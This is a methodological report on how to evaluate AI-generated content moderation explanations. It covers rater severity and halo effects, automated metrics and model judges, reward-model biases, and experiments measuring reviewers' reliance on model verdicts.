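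Estimating how strict reviewers are relative to each other requires them to score some of the same explanations. If one reviewer scores explanations 1 to 100 and another scores 101 to 200, lower scores in the second half could mean a stricter reviewer or worse explanations, and no statistical model can separate the two. If both also score the same 20 explanations, the difference between their scores on those 20 gives an estimate of how much stricter one reviewer is.

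Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, applied such a model to 15 trained raters' scores for news summaries. After the adjustment, two systems trained on human feedback moved ahead of every other system and the human-written summaries. The researchers conclude that some systems had looked strong only because lenient raters scored them. This is possible, but most raters had scored every system's summary of an article, so differences in severity should largely have cancelled out in the raw averages. They also fitted a separate model for each system, which makes the adjusted scores hard to compare. They call the results a proof of concept.

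### What a Rasch model found about language models

*Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) used the method to compare language models with people as judges of hate speech. Nine models rated social media comments, rather than explanations, by answering ten questions, such as whether a comment is insulting or calls for violence. More than 11,000 people had already answered the same questions, so the researchers could place the models on a scale set by human answers.

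All nine models called comments hateful more readily than the median human annotator. In a larger set of 33 models, the more capable ones tended to be less ready to do so (r = 0.52). The difference also varied by question. The models were especially ready to apply the label "hate speech", but generally less ready than expected to agree that a comment dehumanised a group or called for violence or genocide. One comment used profanity to tell an immigrant to learn the language. About 65 percent of people considered it dehumanising, compared with 22 percent of the models.

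Sachdeva and Boudol found such differences by adding a term to the equation for each combination of model and question, and for each combination of model and targeted group. All nine models flagged comments about Muslims more readily than the models' general severity predicted, while comments about gay people generally had to be more hateful before the models flagged them. Reversing the order of the questions made four models significantly less ready to flag comments.

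The model can also reveal a fault in the scale. Each step up an answer scale should require a more hateful comment than the step before. On the dehumanisation, violence and genocide questions, the language models' steps were out of order, so the five answers did not work as five levels. Yet alpha for the violence question was 0.758, which many researchers would accept without further checks.

A study of explanations could use the same extra terms to check whether a reviewer is unusually strict on one question or in one language, though with only a few reviewers the estimates will be imprecise. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) points out that the standard model also assumes a reviewer's severity stays the same. It would therefore miss someone who becomes stricter as she gets tired. The model also measures severity relative to the other reviewers or to a chosen reference,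 so it cannot detect a mistake the whole panel shares.

### The halo effect

Because of the halo effect, a reviewer who dislikes an explanation may mark it down for clarity as well as usefulness. This raises the correlation between the two scores. But a high correlation does not prove a halo effect, because good explanations may really be both clear and useful.

The psychiatrists' scores for severity and likelihood of harm had a correlation of 0.914. Jafari and colleagues conclude that the raters relied on an overall sense of risk and did not separate the two factors. That may be true, but the scales also make the two scores correlate, because a reply with no harmful content gets a 5 on both, and most scores were near the top.

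The correlation between empathy and boundaries scores is more revealing. It was 0.901 for Rater B, 0.397 for Rater A and 0.051 for Rater C. All three scored the same replies, so the differences must come from the raters. Rater B's high correlation suggests a halo effect, since a warm reply need not contain a disclaimer. Rater C's correlation is low partly because Rater C gave nearly every reply the same boundaries score.

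Sunkavalli describes a more careful measure, in which the analyst fits a Rasch model and subtracts its predicted scores from each rater's actual scores. If the differences for two qualities still rise and fall together for a given rater, the cause is probably a halo, because the model has already accounted for the quality of the text.

An experiment can test for it directly. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, showed crowd workers some responses that a model had written for a different request. The mismatch makes a response irrelevant, but not less accurate or more self-contradictory. The workers still reported more factual errors and contradictions in these responses. In a moderation study, researchers could attach a few explanations to the wrong posts. Usefulness scores should fall sharply, but clarity scores should stay the same, since the text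 is as easy to restate as before. If clarity scores fall too, reviewers are not separating the two qualities.

Scoring one quality at a time may reduce the halo effect. When Sunkavalli had models score each quality of an essay in a separate request, the effect fell by half. Human reviewers may respond differently from models. They also remember what they have read, so the clarity and usefulness sessions should be several days apart. This takes more time, so a study could try it on part of the sample first.

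### Favouring one's own verdict

A reviewer who thinks a post should stay up may dislike any explanation for removing it. This bias is likely to matter if a moderation model behaves like the ones Sachdeva and Boudol tested, because its reviewers will often read arguments for removing posts they would have left up.

A good way to find this bias is to compare the scores that reviewers who agree and disagree with the model give the same explanations, using verdicts the reviewers entered before they saw the model's. Comparing scores across different explanations is not enough, because reviewers should disagree with wrong verdicts, and explanations of wrong verdicts may really be worse. Suppose reviewers were divided on 60 posts, and those who agreed with the model gave its explanations an average of 4.1 for clarity, while those who disagreed gave them 3.3. The difference of 0.8 cannot come from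 the text, but it could come from severity if the reviewers who usually agree with the model are also the lenient ones, so the analyst should adjust for that first.

Clarity scores suit this test better than usefulness scores. A reviewer who thinks the exception applies has a good reason to score explanation A low on usefulness, but not on clarity.

Researchers can reduce the bias by including a clear explanation of a wrong verdict in the practice session. They can also have a model write explanations for both possible verdicts on the same post. If a reviewer consistently prefers the one that supports her own verdict, they can estimate the size of the bias and report it with the results.

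### Fluent, long and confident text

Explanation A is worded with more certainty than explanation B, which includes the word "maybe". Hosking and colleagues studied the effect of such certainty by instructing language models to answer either authoritatively or cautiously. One group of crowd workers looked for errors in the answers, a second scored overall quality, and a third scored assertiveness. The researchers themselves checked a subset of the answers to estimate the true error rates.

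The crowd workers missed many factual errors, and they missed more in the assertive answers. They reported more factual errors in the cautious answers than in ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer there. Scores for assertiveness and overall quality had a correlation of 0.68. Different people scored the two, so the correlation cannot be explained by one rater's impression of an answer influencing both scores, but better answers may also sound more assertive.

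These were crowd workers judging models from 2023 or earlier, and trained reviewers may be harder to impress. Later experiments also show a more complicated picture:

- *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) reports that surer wording made people more confident in a model's answers. Longer explanations did so too, without helping people tell right answers from wrong ones.
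- *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) summarises two further experiments. In one, phrases such as "I'm not sure" lowered people's confidence in a model's answer but made their own answers more accurate. In the other, people were more satisfied with plain advice than with advice that contained either hedges or confident phrases.
- In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), a model hedged when its own estimates were uncertain. People accepted its wrong turns 16 percentage points less often, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.22). The sample was too small to rule out a real effect.

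Tone seems to affect people's trust, but confident wording is not always trusted more, and plain wording may be the safest choice. Reviewers have little reason to treat tone as evidence of accuracy. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) reports that 75 percent of language models' wrong answers contained no hedge. Hedged answers were wrong 64 percent of the time and unhedged answers 40 percent, so a hedge is a weak warning sign.

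Polished prose has a similar effect. In *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026), raters tended to prefer scientific texts that a language model had rewritten, especially when judging clarity. A higher clarity score may be fair, and polish becomes a problem only if it also raises usefulness scores.

To find out, researchers can add rewritten explanations to the sample. A fluent version of B might read: "The post compares a nationality to rats, which the policy prohibits. However, the user is quoting another man and seems to condemn him, so the exception may apply." Its clarity score should rise, but its usefulness score should stay at 5, because it contains the same information. If reviewers gave the clumsy version only a 3 for usefulness, they were marking down its style. A padded version of A, with more words but no new facts, would test whether reviewers prefer longer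 explanations. The two versions should go to different reviewers, or to the same reviewers several weeks apart.

Hosking and colleagues suggest using trained raters, precise instructions and several examples to reduce bias. Concrete scale descriptions should also help, because tone is less likely to affect a score for "mentions the relevant exception" than a score for "is helpful".

### When to average and when to report a disagreement

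Averaging scores makes sense when reviewers are trying to answer the same question and differ because of mistakes, inattention or close calls between a 3 and a 4. It is also acceptable when some reviewers score more harshly than others, provided that everyone scored the same explanations or the analyst has adjusted for the difference.

Averaging scores makes less sense when reviewers apply different rules. The three psychiatrists' average for boundaries is 3.2, close to the scale's description of a partial disclaimer. That would be a misleading summary, because one psychiatrist required a reminder that the user was talking to an AI and another did not. A more informative report would give the average for Raters A and B (3.7) separately from Rater C's (2.1) and explain what Rater C required.

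People can invent a principle for their scores afterwards, so an interview alone cannot establish that a disagreement is about rules. The researchers should write down the competing rules and have all the reviewers rescore about 20 explanations under each. If the reviewers agree whenever they use the same rule, the rules caused the disagreement. If they still disagree, the cause is probably severity, noise or a vague scale. Borderline cases are the most useful to rescore. In *Definitional Sensitivity in Media Bias Detection* (2026), ratings depended on which definition of bias the annotators received, and for most types of bias the effect was larger for articles in the middle of the scale.

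Jafari and colleagues doubt that discussion can resolve such differences in psychiatry, where, as one rater put it, "There's no blood test for a good response." They recommend that experts state their standards before rating, so that researchers can report scores separately for each standard. Lin and colleagues similarly propose that automated evaluators present several plausible expert judgements instead of imitating one expert.

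Moderation differs from psychiatry because somebody is responsible for the policy. If reviewers disagree about whether an explanation must mention an exception that the post only faintly suggests, the policy team can decide and reviewers can apply its decision. The law already settles some questions. The psychiatrists' dispute about disclaimers resembles the question of whether a notice to a user must disclose that a machine was involved, but European law requires that disclosure where it applies, so a platform should not settle the question by averaging opinions.

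Until the policy team decides, the platform can score each explanation under both rules. It can use explanations that pass under both, reject those that fail under both, and send the rest to the policy team as examples of what it has to decide.

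## Comparing the scores with automated metrics and model judges

Three reviewers need about 30 hours to score 200 explanations once, and a large platform makes many more decisions than that every day. Researchers would like an automated score that matches reviewers' scores closely enough to replace some of the reviewers' work. They usually test a candidate by correlating it with the reviewers' scores. A low correlation may mean that the automated score misses something reviewers notice, or that the reviewers' scores are too noisy for anything to predict well.

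### How metrics compare an explanation with a reference

Most automated metrics compare the model's explanation with a reference explanation. BLEU, developed for machine translation, calculates the shares of the explanation's single words and two-, three- and four-word sequences that also occur in the reference. It combines these four shares into one score, which it lowers if the explanation is shorter than the reference. ROUGE, developed for summarization, usually gives the share of the reference's words that also occur in the explanation.

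Suppose the reference for the post about the man on the bus is "The post quotes the insult to condemn it, so it is allowed." The table compares two explanations with that reference.

| | "The post quotes the insult to endorse it, so it is banned." | "This is counter-speech, which the policy permits." |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning | the opposite of the reference | correct |
| Words shared with the reference | 10 of 12 | 2 of 7 |
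| ROUGE (single words) | 0.83 | 0.17 |
| BLEU | 0.63 | 0 |

The correct explanation shares only the words "is" and "the" with the reference. They have no two consecutive words in common, so its BLEU score is zero. The wrong explanation scores far better on both metrics because it differs from the reference in only two words out of twelve.

BERTScore compares words by meaning instead of spelling. It uses a language model to turn each word into a list of numbers, called an embedding, which reflects how the word is used in its sentence. It then matches each word with the most similar word in the other text and averages the similarities. "Permits" can therefore count as similar to "allowed". But "condemn" and "endorse" may also count as similar to each other, since they occur in the same kinds of sentences. If the ten unchanged words have a similarity of 0.95 and the two swapped words 0.70, the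 wrong explanation averages 0.91. The correct explanation would need the same average to tie, even though some of its words, such as "which", have no counterpart in the reference.

A model judge receives the explanation, usually with the post and a list of criteria and sometimes with a reference, and returns a score. A capable judge should detect that "endorse" reverses the meaning. But its scores depend on the model and the prompt, so researchers have to check them against people's scores for each new use.

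### A survey of 15 AI researchers

*Is Explanation All You Need?* (Di Bonaventura, Siciliani and colleagues, 2024) is an early comparison of metrics with expert opinion on explanations of abusive language. The experts were 15 people working in AI, not content reviewers. On average, they rated their own expertise in abusive-language research at 2.47 out of 5, between "advanced beginner" and "competent".

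The participants first rated how useful and trustworthy they would find a system that explained its classifications, compared with one that only classified. They then had an hour to work through a sample of 70 texts from HateXplain and the Implicit Hate Corpus. For each text, they judged whether the reference explanation was correct. If they thought it was, they rated three model explanations against it from 1 to 3. The model explanations came from FLAN-Alpaca, FLAN-T5, mT0 and Llama 2, prompted and trained in various ways. Afterwards, they answered the questions about usefulness and trust again.

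Participants' ratings of usefulness fell by 47.78 percent and their ratings of trustworthiness by 64.32 percent. More than half had expected explanations to be "highly useful", but the most common answer afterwards was "moderately unuseful", the second-lowest on the scale. The fall measures disappointment, because participants first rated an imagined system and then rated fairly small models from 2022 and 2023. It is not evidence about current models. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.38, which by the usual threshold is too low even for tentative conclusions.

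Di Bonaventura and colleagues also ranked the systems by the experts' scores and by each metric, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings:

| Metric | What it compares | Implicit Hate Corpus | HateXplain |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | embeddings | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| METEOR | words, including stems and synonyms | 0.64 | 0.89 |
| chrF | runs of characters | 0.57 | 0.83 |
| ROUGE | words | 0.50 | 0.86 |
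| BLEU | words and runs of words | 0.27 | 0.11 |

BERTScore's correlation of 0.91 is high, but it was calculated across whole systems. Averaging over many explanations removes much of the error in individual scores, so a metric can rank systems well and still be unreliable for individual explanations. There were also few systems. The combinations that Di Bonaventura and colleagues describe add up to 14, which would give rough 95 percent intervals of 0.73 to 0.97 for BERTScore on HateXplain and −0.45 to 0.61 for BLEU. On the Implicit Hate Corpus, the intervals for the two metrics overlap.

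The design also favoured metrics that use a reference, because the experts rated explanations by comparing them with it. The references were often poor. They followed a template, such as a list of the hateful words in the text, and the participants did not rate 38.55 percent of them as good explanations. These metrics score an explanation by how close it is to the reference, whatever the reference's quality.

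### A metric without a reference

Hu and Lee (2026), in *HateXScore*, avoid bad references by not using any. Their metric averages four checks of an explanation:

- whether it states a conclusion;
- whether the words it quotes matter to the model, judged by hiding them and seeing how far the model's estimated probability of hate changes;
- whether it names a protected group;
- whether the verdict, the quotation and the group fit together.

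For a verdict of "hateful", the last check requires an influential quotation and a named group. Explanation A wrongly defends the removal, but it would score (1 + 0.8 + 1 + 1) / 4 = 0.95 if it stated its conclusion and hiding "Ruritanians are rats" changed the probability by 0.8.

When the verdict is "not hateful", the printed formula gives zero on the last check to any explanation that names a protected group. An explanation that correctly says the user quotes an insult to Ruritanians in order to condemn it can therefore score at most 0.75. Leaving out the group would not help, because the explanation would then lose the point for naming one. The metric thus favours the wrong explanation in the kind of case where a reviewer needs help.

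Hu and Lee report strong agreement between their metric and three annotators with moderation experience, who checked 600 explanations. But the annotators answered yes-or-no questions about the quotation and the group, so their answers do not show whether high-scoring explanations are useful. Hu and Lee also calculated a single kappa for all four raters, counting the metric as one, which can hide a poor metric. If the three people agreed perfectly, their answers were split evenly between yes and no, and the metric's outputs were random, kappa would still be about 0.5, because three of the six pairs of raters are pairs of people.

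### Model judges and the choice of scale

In *ChatGPT Rates Natural Language Explanation Quality Like Humans* (Huang, Kwak and colleagues, 2024), trained graduate students rated 300 human-written explanations from 1 to 7 for informativeness and clarity. A third of the explanations concerned implicit hate speech. A May 2023 version of ChatGPT rated the same texts. The students' ratings took 30 hours and cost $450, while ChatGPT's took two hours and cost $2.

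The researchers also grouped the scores into two or three levels. The table gives ChatGPT's F1 score for the hate speech explanations, with the students' ratings as the correct answers. The figure in brackets is the result of always giving the most common rating.

| Scale | Informativeness | Clarity |
|---|---|---|
| 2 levels | 0.97 (0.96) | 0.95 (0.96) |
| 3 levels | 0.87 (0.74) | 0.81 (0.71) |
| 7 levels | 0.58 (0.28) | 0.46 (0.23) |

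Huang and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT matches people better on scales with fewer levels. For hate speech, the two-level result is weak evidence of this, because nearly every explanation was in the upper level and a rule that always answered "high" did about as well. ChatGPT's advantage over a rule that always gives the same answer was largest with seven levels, where it gave the exact score more often. Its typical error was still slightly larger than the rule's (0.86 points against 0.80 for informativeness), because it missed by more when it was wrong.

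### When judges rank systems

Much of the support for model judges comes from rankings of systems. In *SafeWatch*, Chen, Pinto and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o and people score explanations from seven video moderation systems on a scale from 0 to 10. Both put the researchers' own system first. People placed Gemini 1.5 Pro second, with 7.91, but GPT-4o placed it fourth, with 5.33. LlavaGuard got 7.02 from people and 4.30 from GPT-4o, the lowest score of all. The correlation between the two rankings is 0.75, but a platform choosing the second-best system would have chosen differently depending on whose scores it used.

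The judges in *ExPO-HM* were more consistent with one another. Five language models scored how well explanations of hateful memes matched a human reference. Their averages for the best system ranged from 5.0 to 7.0 out of 10, but all five scored the same system highest. People preferred it too, but they compared only two systems, so they had a 50% chance of agreeing with the judges by luck. Comparing too few systems is a common weakness of such studies. *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.60 between a judge and people, but with only five systems the p-value was 0.28.

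Model judges do worse on individual texts. In *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech*, Alali, Ocampo and Ceolin (2026) compared 12 open-weight models with expert ratings of 1,400 replies to hateful posts. The best model's scores had a weighted kappa of 0.19 and a rank correlation of 0.42 with the experts' scores. When the models directly chose the better of two replies, the best kappa was 0.25. Inferring the choice from a model's separate scores raised this to 0.35, so direct comparison is not always better.

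One pair of model judges reached a kappa of 0.76 with each other, but neither exceeded 0.21 with the experts on the same task. Model judges, like reviewers, can agree with each other and still be wrong. These results may understate what judges can do now, because Alali and colleagues tested only open models, which are no longer recent. The experts also gave about 95 percent of replies a 1 or a 2 for coherence, which tends to lower kappa.

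### A penalty for naming the offence

Some automated scorers give explanations lower scores for using words that a good explanation needs. Vecchi, Britto and colleagues (2026), in *HARM*, studied reward models, which developers train to predict which of two answers people would prefer and then use to train other models. They had models write explanations of offensive and harmless posts, given either the post alone, the post with a label for offensiveness, or the post with the label, the targeted group and the stereotype.

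Two general-purpose reward models preferred the fullest explanation to the one based on the label in only 23 and 28 percent of comparisons. Four small language models acting as judges did so in 11 percent, though ties may partly explain that figure. Explanations with the offensive details removed received rewards 37 percent higher on average. A reward model could therefore score "The post contains inappropriate remarks about a nationality" above "The post compares Ruritanians to rats", even though the first is much less useful to a reviewer.

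For offensive posts, crowd workers preferred the fullest explanation to the one based on the label 59 percent of the time. The reward model that Vecchi and colleagues trained to favour fuller explanations scored the fullest one higher in 79 percent of these comparisons. That figure measures agreement with an order the researchers had chosen. A model that followed the order perfectly would match the crowd workers' preferences on offensive posts only 59 percent of the time.

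Anyone who uses a reward model or a judge on moderation explanations can check for this penalty by scoring pairs that differ only in whether they quote the offending words.

### A stricter and cheaper judge

In *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked a much newer judge, GPT-6 Astra, to decide whether a written rationale about a persuasive image was grounded in what the image shows. This task resembles checking whether an explanation describes a post correctly. An earlier judge based on GPT-5 had a kappa of only 0.145 with the majority judgement of three human annotators. Kappa rose to 0.418 after the researchers changed the model, rewrote the instructions and added five examples, but we cannot tell which change helped most.

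On 300 new cases, the results were:

| | People accepted | People rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Judge accepted | 238 | 9 |
| Judge rejected | 33 | 20 |

The judge was stricter than the people, rejecting 53 rationales to their 29. Lee and colleagues point out that people accepted 96.4 percent of the rationales the judge accepted, and suggest using the judge as a conservative screen. That is reasonable, but people accepted 90.3 percent of all the rationales, so screening raised the acceptance rate by only six points. The judge also accepted 9 of the 29 rationales that people rejected, or 31 percent.

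The model judge cost about $0.017 per rationale. Three annotators spending a minute each at $12 an hour would cost $0.60, about 35 times as much. Experienced reviewers who take three minutes and earn more would cost even more.

### Do people catch nuance that metrics miss?

Researchers often defend expert rating on the ground that people notice nuance. The argument has four premises:

1. The quality of an explanation sometimes depends on a distinction that its wording barely shows.
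2. Reviewers notice such distinctions.
3. Automated scores miss them.
4. These distinctions account for most of the gap between the two sets of scores.

If all four premises hold, the reviewers' scores are better wherever the two differ. The example of "condemn" and "endorse" establishes the first premise. Whether the next two hold depends on the kind of nuance.

**Use and mention.** A person who repeats an insult to condemn it mentions the words without using them against anyone. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) found that language models often missed this distinction and so classified counter-speech as harmful. A model judge with this weakness would give explanation A a high score. But prompts that taught the distinction reduced the errors, so the weakness is not fixed.

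Participants in Di Bonaventura and colleagues' survey reported that the models' explanations often contained logical errors, especially about sarcasm and self-deprecating humour. This is some evidence that people notice when a model has missed a joke. The survey did not examine whether the metrics also gave those explanations low scores.

The second premise is often false when a judgement depends on local meaning. A reviewer who doesn't know a local slur will miss it, while a language model may know it. Meta's reviewers may have misread the posts about abortion for a similar reason.

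BLEU scores do not show whether an explanation omits an important policy exception or a trivial detail. A model judge that receives the policy can at least look for the exception and, if prompted, assess whether the explanation addresses it. Reviewers have the advantage when the written policy does not describe how the company applies it.

The third premise is therefore safe to assume for metrics that count words, because their failure follows from how they work. For model judges, researchers have to test it with the particular model, prompt and policy. Researchers take the fourth premise for granted more often than the others, but noise in the reviewers' own scores could make it false.

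### The highest correlation that noisy scores allow

Suppose an average score consists of the explanation's quality, as reviewers in general would see it, plus random error. Reliability is the share of the variation that comes from quality. A perfect metric would give exactly the quality and could not predict the error, so

highest possible correlation = √reliability

*Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) takes this rule from classical test theory. With a reliability of 0.525, the figure for the average of three psychiatrists' ratings, the highest correlation any metric could be expected to reach is √0.525, or 0.72. A correlation of 0.72 would therefore not show that the metric had missed much nuance.

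The same rule lets us correct an observed correlation for noise in the scores. If a metric correlates at 0.42 with these average scores, its estimated correlation with the underlying quality is 0.42 / 0.72, or 0.58. Noise accounts for part of the shortfall, but 0.58 is still far from a perfect correlation. In *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026), the correction raised a model's correlation with people's ratings of street images only from 0.262 to 0.355, so most of the model's shortfall was not due to noise in the ratings.

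An automated score may contain noise too. A model judge can give the same text a 3 on one run and a 4 on the next. If the judge's reliability is 0.80, the limit falls to √(0.525 × 0.80), or about 0.65.

A metric's correlation with the panel's average can also be compared with the correlation expected from one more reviewer. *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026) distinguishes this standard from the theoretical limit. One psychiatrist's scores had a reliability of 0.269 and the average of three had a reliability of 0.525, so another psychiatrist's scores would be expected to correlate with that average at √(0.269 × 0.525), or 0.38. A metric with a correlation of 0.42 would predict the average slightly better than another psychiatrist would, even though 0.42 is well below the theoretical limit of 0.72.

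The limit of 0.72 is an estimate, and the true limit in that study was probably higher. The figure of 0.525 appears to count differences in how severely reviewers score as error, but these differences do not affect correlations when every reviewer scores everything. Reviewers can also disagree more about some posts than others. *Rho-Perfect* (Cumlin, 2026) offers an estimate of the limit that allows for this.

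"Quality" in this calculation also includes any mistake the reviewers share, so a metric that avoided the mistake would have a lower correlation with their scores.

### A test that separates nuance from noise

A second panel of the same size is enough to check whether noise in the reviewers' scores alone explains a metric's imperfect correlation with them. If it did, the two panels' scores would correlate only because both reflect the quality that the metric measures. A metric that correlated at 0.42 with each panel would then imply a correlation of about 0.18 (0.42 × 0.42) between the panels. If the panels actually correlate at 0.525, their scores share something that the metric doesn't measure.

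That shared element might be nuance, but it might also be a liking for polished prose. To find out which, researchers need explanations for which they already know the better answer:

1. Write pairs of explanations that differ in one subtle respect, such as whether the user quotes an insult to condemn it or to endorse it. Fifty pairs for each of the four kinds of nuance would make 200.
2. Write 200 control pairs with an obvious difference, such as a correct rule and an irrelevant one.
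3. Have policy specialists and native speakers who will not take part in the rating decide which explanation in each pair is better.
4. Mix the texts, so that reviewers do not see the two versions together, and collect scores from the reviewers, the metrics and the model judge.
5. Count how often each of them gives the better explanation the higher score.

Suppose the reviewers and the judge are both right on 92 percent of the controls, but the reviewers are right on 88 percent of the subtle pairs and the judge on only 60 percent. The judge then has a specific weakness with nuance, which noise cannot explain. If the judge also got 88 percent of the subtle pairs right, the nuance argument would fail for that judge, and a low correlation in the main study would need another explanation. The reviewers could also do worse than the judge, most plausibly on local meaning. With 50 pairs of one kind,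 a result of 60 percent has a margin of error of about 14 points either way, so small differences between the kinds could be due to chance.

Researchers who cannot run a new study can reuse existing scores. *Beyond correlation* (2024) recommends grouping items by how much people agree on them before comparing people's scores with a metric's. If the metric still differs from the reviewers on items where they agree closely, the difference is hard to attribute to noise in their scores. But these items are often the easy ones, with little variation in their scores, and reviewers agree on some of them only by chance. It is safer to use half of the reviewers' scores to select the items and the other half to make the comparison.

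### Using both

A simple program can check whether the words an explanation quotes are in the post and whether the clause it cites exists in the policy, so finding these faults requires neither a reviewer nor a model judge. BLEU and ROUGE add little to these checks because their scores reflect wording more than quality.

A model judge can then score everything, with reviewers scoring a sample to correct it. Suppose a platform has 10,000 explanations and the judge accepts 8,200 of them. Reviewers check 300 of the accepted explanations and 300 of the rejected ones, and find 96 percent and 62 percent acceptable, roughly the rates in the study by Lee and colleagues. The estimated share of acceptable explanations is

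(8,200 × 0.96 + 1,800 × 0.62) / 10,000 ≈ 90 percent

Using the judge alone would have given a figure of 82 percent. At the prices Lee and colleagues assume, the judge costs $170 and the human ratings cost $360, compared with $6,000 for having people rate everything. The human-rated sample has to include explanations the judge accepted, because those contain the faults it missed.

The platform should draw a new sample whenever it changes the judge, the prompt or the policy, and keep separate results for each language and for correct and incorrect verdicts. Reviewers should spend their remaining time on cases where the judge is known to be weak, such as quoted insults, or where its score differs sharply from a reviewer's. Policy specialists can settle a few dozen of those disagreements, and their decisions will show whether the prompt or the reviewers' training needs to change.

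## Testing whether explanations rated useful improve decisions

To establish whether an explanation improves decisions, researchers have to compare reviewers' decisions with and without it. Usefulness scores from reviewers or a model judge cannot establish this. The survey *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) describes the main aim of such explanations as helping moderators judge faster, more accurately and more consistently. Researchers need to measure all three, because reviewers can become faster and more consistent without becoming more accurate.

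### Running the test

Suppose a platform has 200 posts with its model's verdicts, and policy specialists have already decided which verdicts are wrong. Each reviewer decides 100 posts with the verdict and the explanation on the screen, and the other 100 with the verdict alone. Nobody sees a post twice, because she might remember it. Four equal groups of reviewers balance the order:

| Group | First half of the session | Second half |
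|---|---|---|
| 1 | posts 1–100 with explanations | posts 101–200 without |
| 2 | posts 1–100 without | posts 101–200 with explanations |
| 3 | posts 101–200 with explanations | posts 1–100 without |
| 4 | posts 101–200 without | posts 1–100 with explanations |

Every post then appears equally often with and without its explanation, and equally often early and late, so differences in difficulty, practice and tiredness cannot bias the comparison. The explanation should appear with the post, as it would in a real queue, rather than after the reviewer has entered her own verdict, as in a rating session. For each decision, the researchers record whether it was correct, how long it took and whether the reviewer accepted the model's verdict.

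Both conditions should show the verdict, because the verdict alone can change decisions. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, asked crowd workers whether the food on a plate contained more than a given share of fat. They were right 46 percent of the time without help, 68 percent with an AI's recommendation, and 74 percent with a recommendation and an explanation. Without the group that saw only recommendations, the explanations would have appeared to add 28 points instead of six.

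### Why overall accuracy is not enough

Here is an invented result for 100 verdicts, of which 80 are right and 20 wrong. The counts are averages over several reviewers.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right verdicts accepted | 72 of 80 (90%) | 78.4 of 80 (98%) |
| Wrong verdicts accepted | 8 of 20 (40%) | 14 of 20 (70%) |
| Correct decisions | 72 + 12 = 84 | 78.4 + 6 = 84.4 |

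Accuracy barely changes because the reviewers overrule 6.4 fewer right verdicts but accept 14 wrong ones instead of 8. Overruling a right verdict leaves a recorded disagreement that someone can look into, but when a reviewer accepts a wrong one, she and the model agree, so probably nobody will check it again unless the user appeals.

*From Text to Trust* (2025) measures these two mistakes separately. Overreliance is the share of the AI's wrong decisions that people follow, and underreliance is the share of its right decisions that they reject. In the example, overreliance rises from 40 to 70 percent and underreliance falls from 10 to 2 percent.

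The effect of explanations on overall accuracy also depends on how often the model is right. With the same acceptance rates and a model that is right 95 percent of the time, explanations would raise accuracy from 88.5 to 94.6 percent. With a model that is right half the time, they would lower it from 75 to 64 percent. Accuracy would not change if the model were right about 79 percent of the time, so the same explanations can appear to help or hurt depending on which cases a study includes.

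Signal detection theory offers a measure of how well people tell right from wrong, separate from their general willingness to accept. It converts each acceptance rate into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve, written z, and takes the difference:

d′ = z(share of right verdicts accepted) − z(share of wrong verdicts accepted)

d′ is 1.53 both without explanations (1.28 − (−0.25)) and with them (2.05 − 0.52). Explanations have made the reviewers in the example more willing to accept, but no better at recognising errors.

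Reviewers would also agree with one another more often when they saw explanations. If each reviewer accepts each verdict independently at the rates above, two reviewers would make the same decision on 76 percent of posts without explanations and 88 percent with them. A platform that tracked only consistency and overall accuracy would see both improve and would see no harm.

Real explanations can have a similar effect. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports a large preregistered experiment in which each participant answered eight questions with a model's help. The questions covered every combination of a right or wrong answer from the model, with or without an explanation, and with or without sources. Explanations made people rely more on the model's answers, both right and wrong.

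The number of wrong verdicts largely determines how big the test must be. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in accepted errors from 40 to 50 percent, researchers need about 385 decisions on wrong verdicts in each condition. Ten reviewers could make these decisions if each judged 39 wrong verdicts with explanations and 39 without. If a fifth of the verdicts are wrong, each reviewer must judge 390 posts, which takes about two hours at 18 seconds per post. The total of 20 hours is less than the 30 hours that three reviewers need to score 200 explanations, though a real study needs somewhat more decisions because those by the same reviewer tend to resemble one another. Making half the verdicts wrong would shorten the test, but reviewers would soon notice and trust the model less than they do at work.

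### Twenty-five reviewers at Snapchat

Calabrese and colleagues ran such an experiment with 25 experienced reviewers at Snapchat. Each judged 2,400 English posts from a public hate speech dataset, 800 in each of three settings. In one setting they saw only the post. In another they also saw a generic explanation, the text of the rule the post supposedly broke. In the third they saw a structured explanation, which highlighted words in the post and labelled their roles. For a post that calls Ruritanians rats, it would mark "Ruritanians" as the target and "are rats" as a dehumanising comparison.

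Every explanation implied that the post broke the policy, but 10 percent of the posts were harmless. In one of these, which resembles the post about the man on the bus, a woman repeats an insult to women and answers it with "Shut up". The original annotation marked those two words as disagreement, but the researchers deleted the mark, so the explanation left out the exception, as explanation A does. In another 10 percent of cases, the post did break the policy but the explanation highlighted the wrong words.

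| | Generic explanations | Structured explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Change in time per post | +0.02 seconds | −1.34 seconds |
| Reviewers who became faster / showed no clear change / became slower | 5 / 13 / 7 | 9 / 13 / 3 |
| Reviewers who used them consistently / when in doubt / not at all | 2 / 20 / 3 | 15 / 8 / 2 |
| Reviewers who preferred them | 2 (8%) | 21 (84%) |

Reviewers spent an average of 18.14 seconds on each post. Structured explanations cut that time by 7.4 percent, or about 18 minutes over 800 posts, while generic explanations did not save any time.

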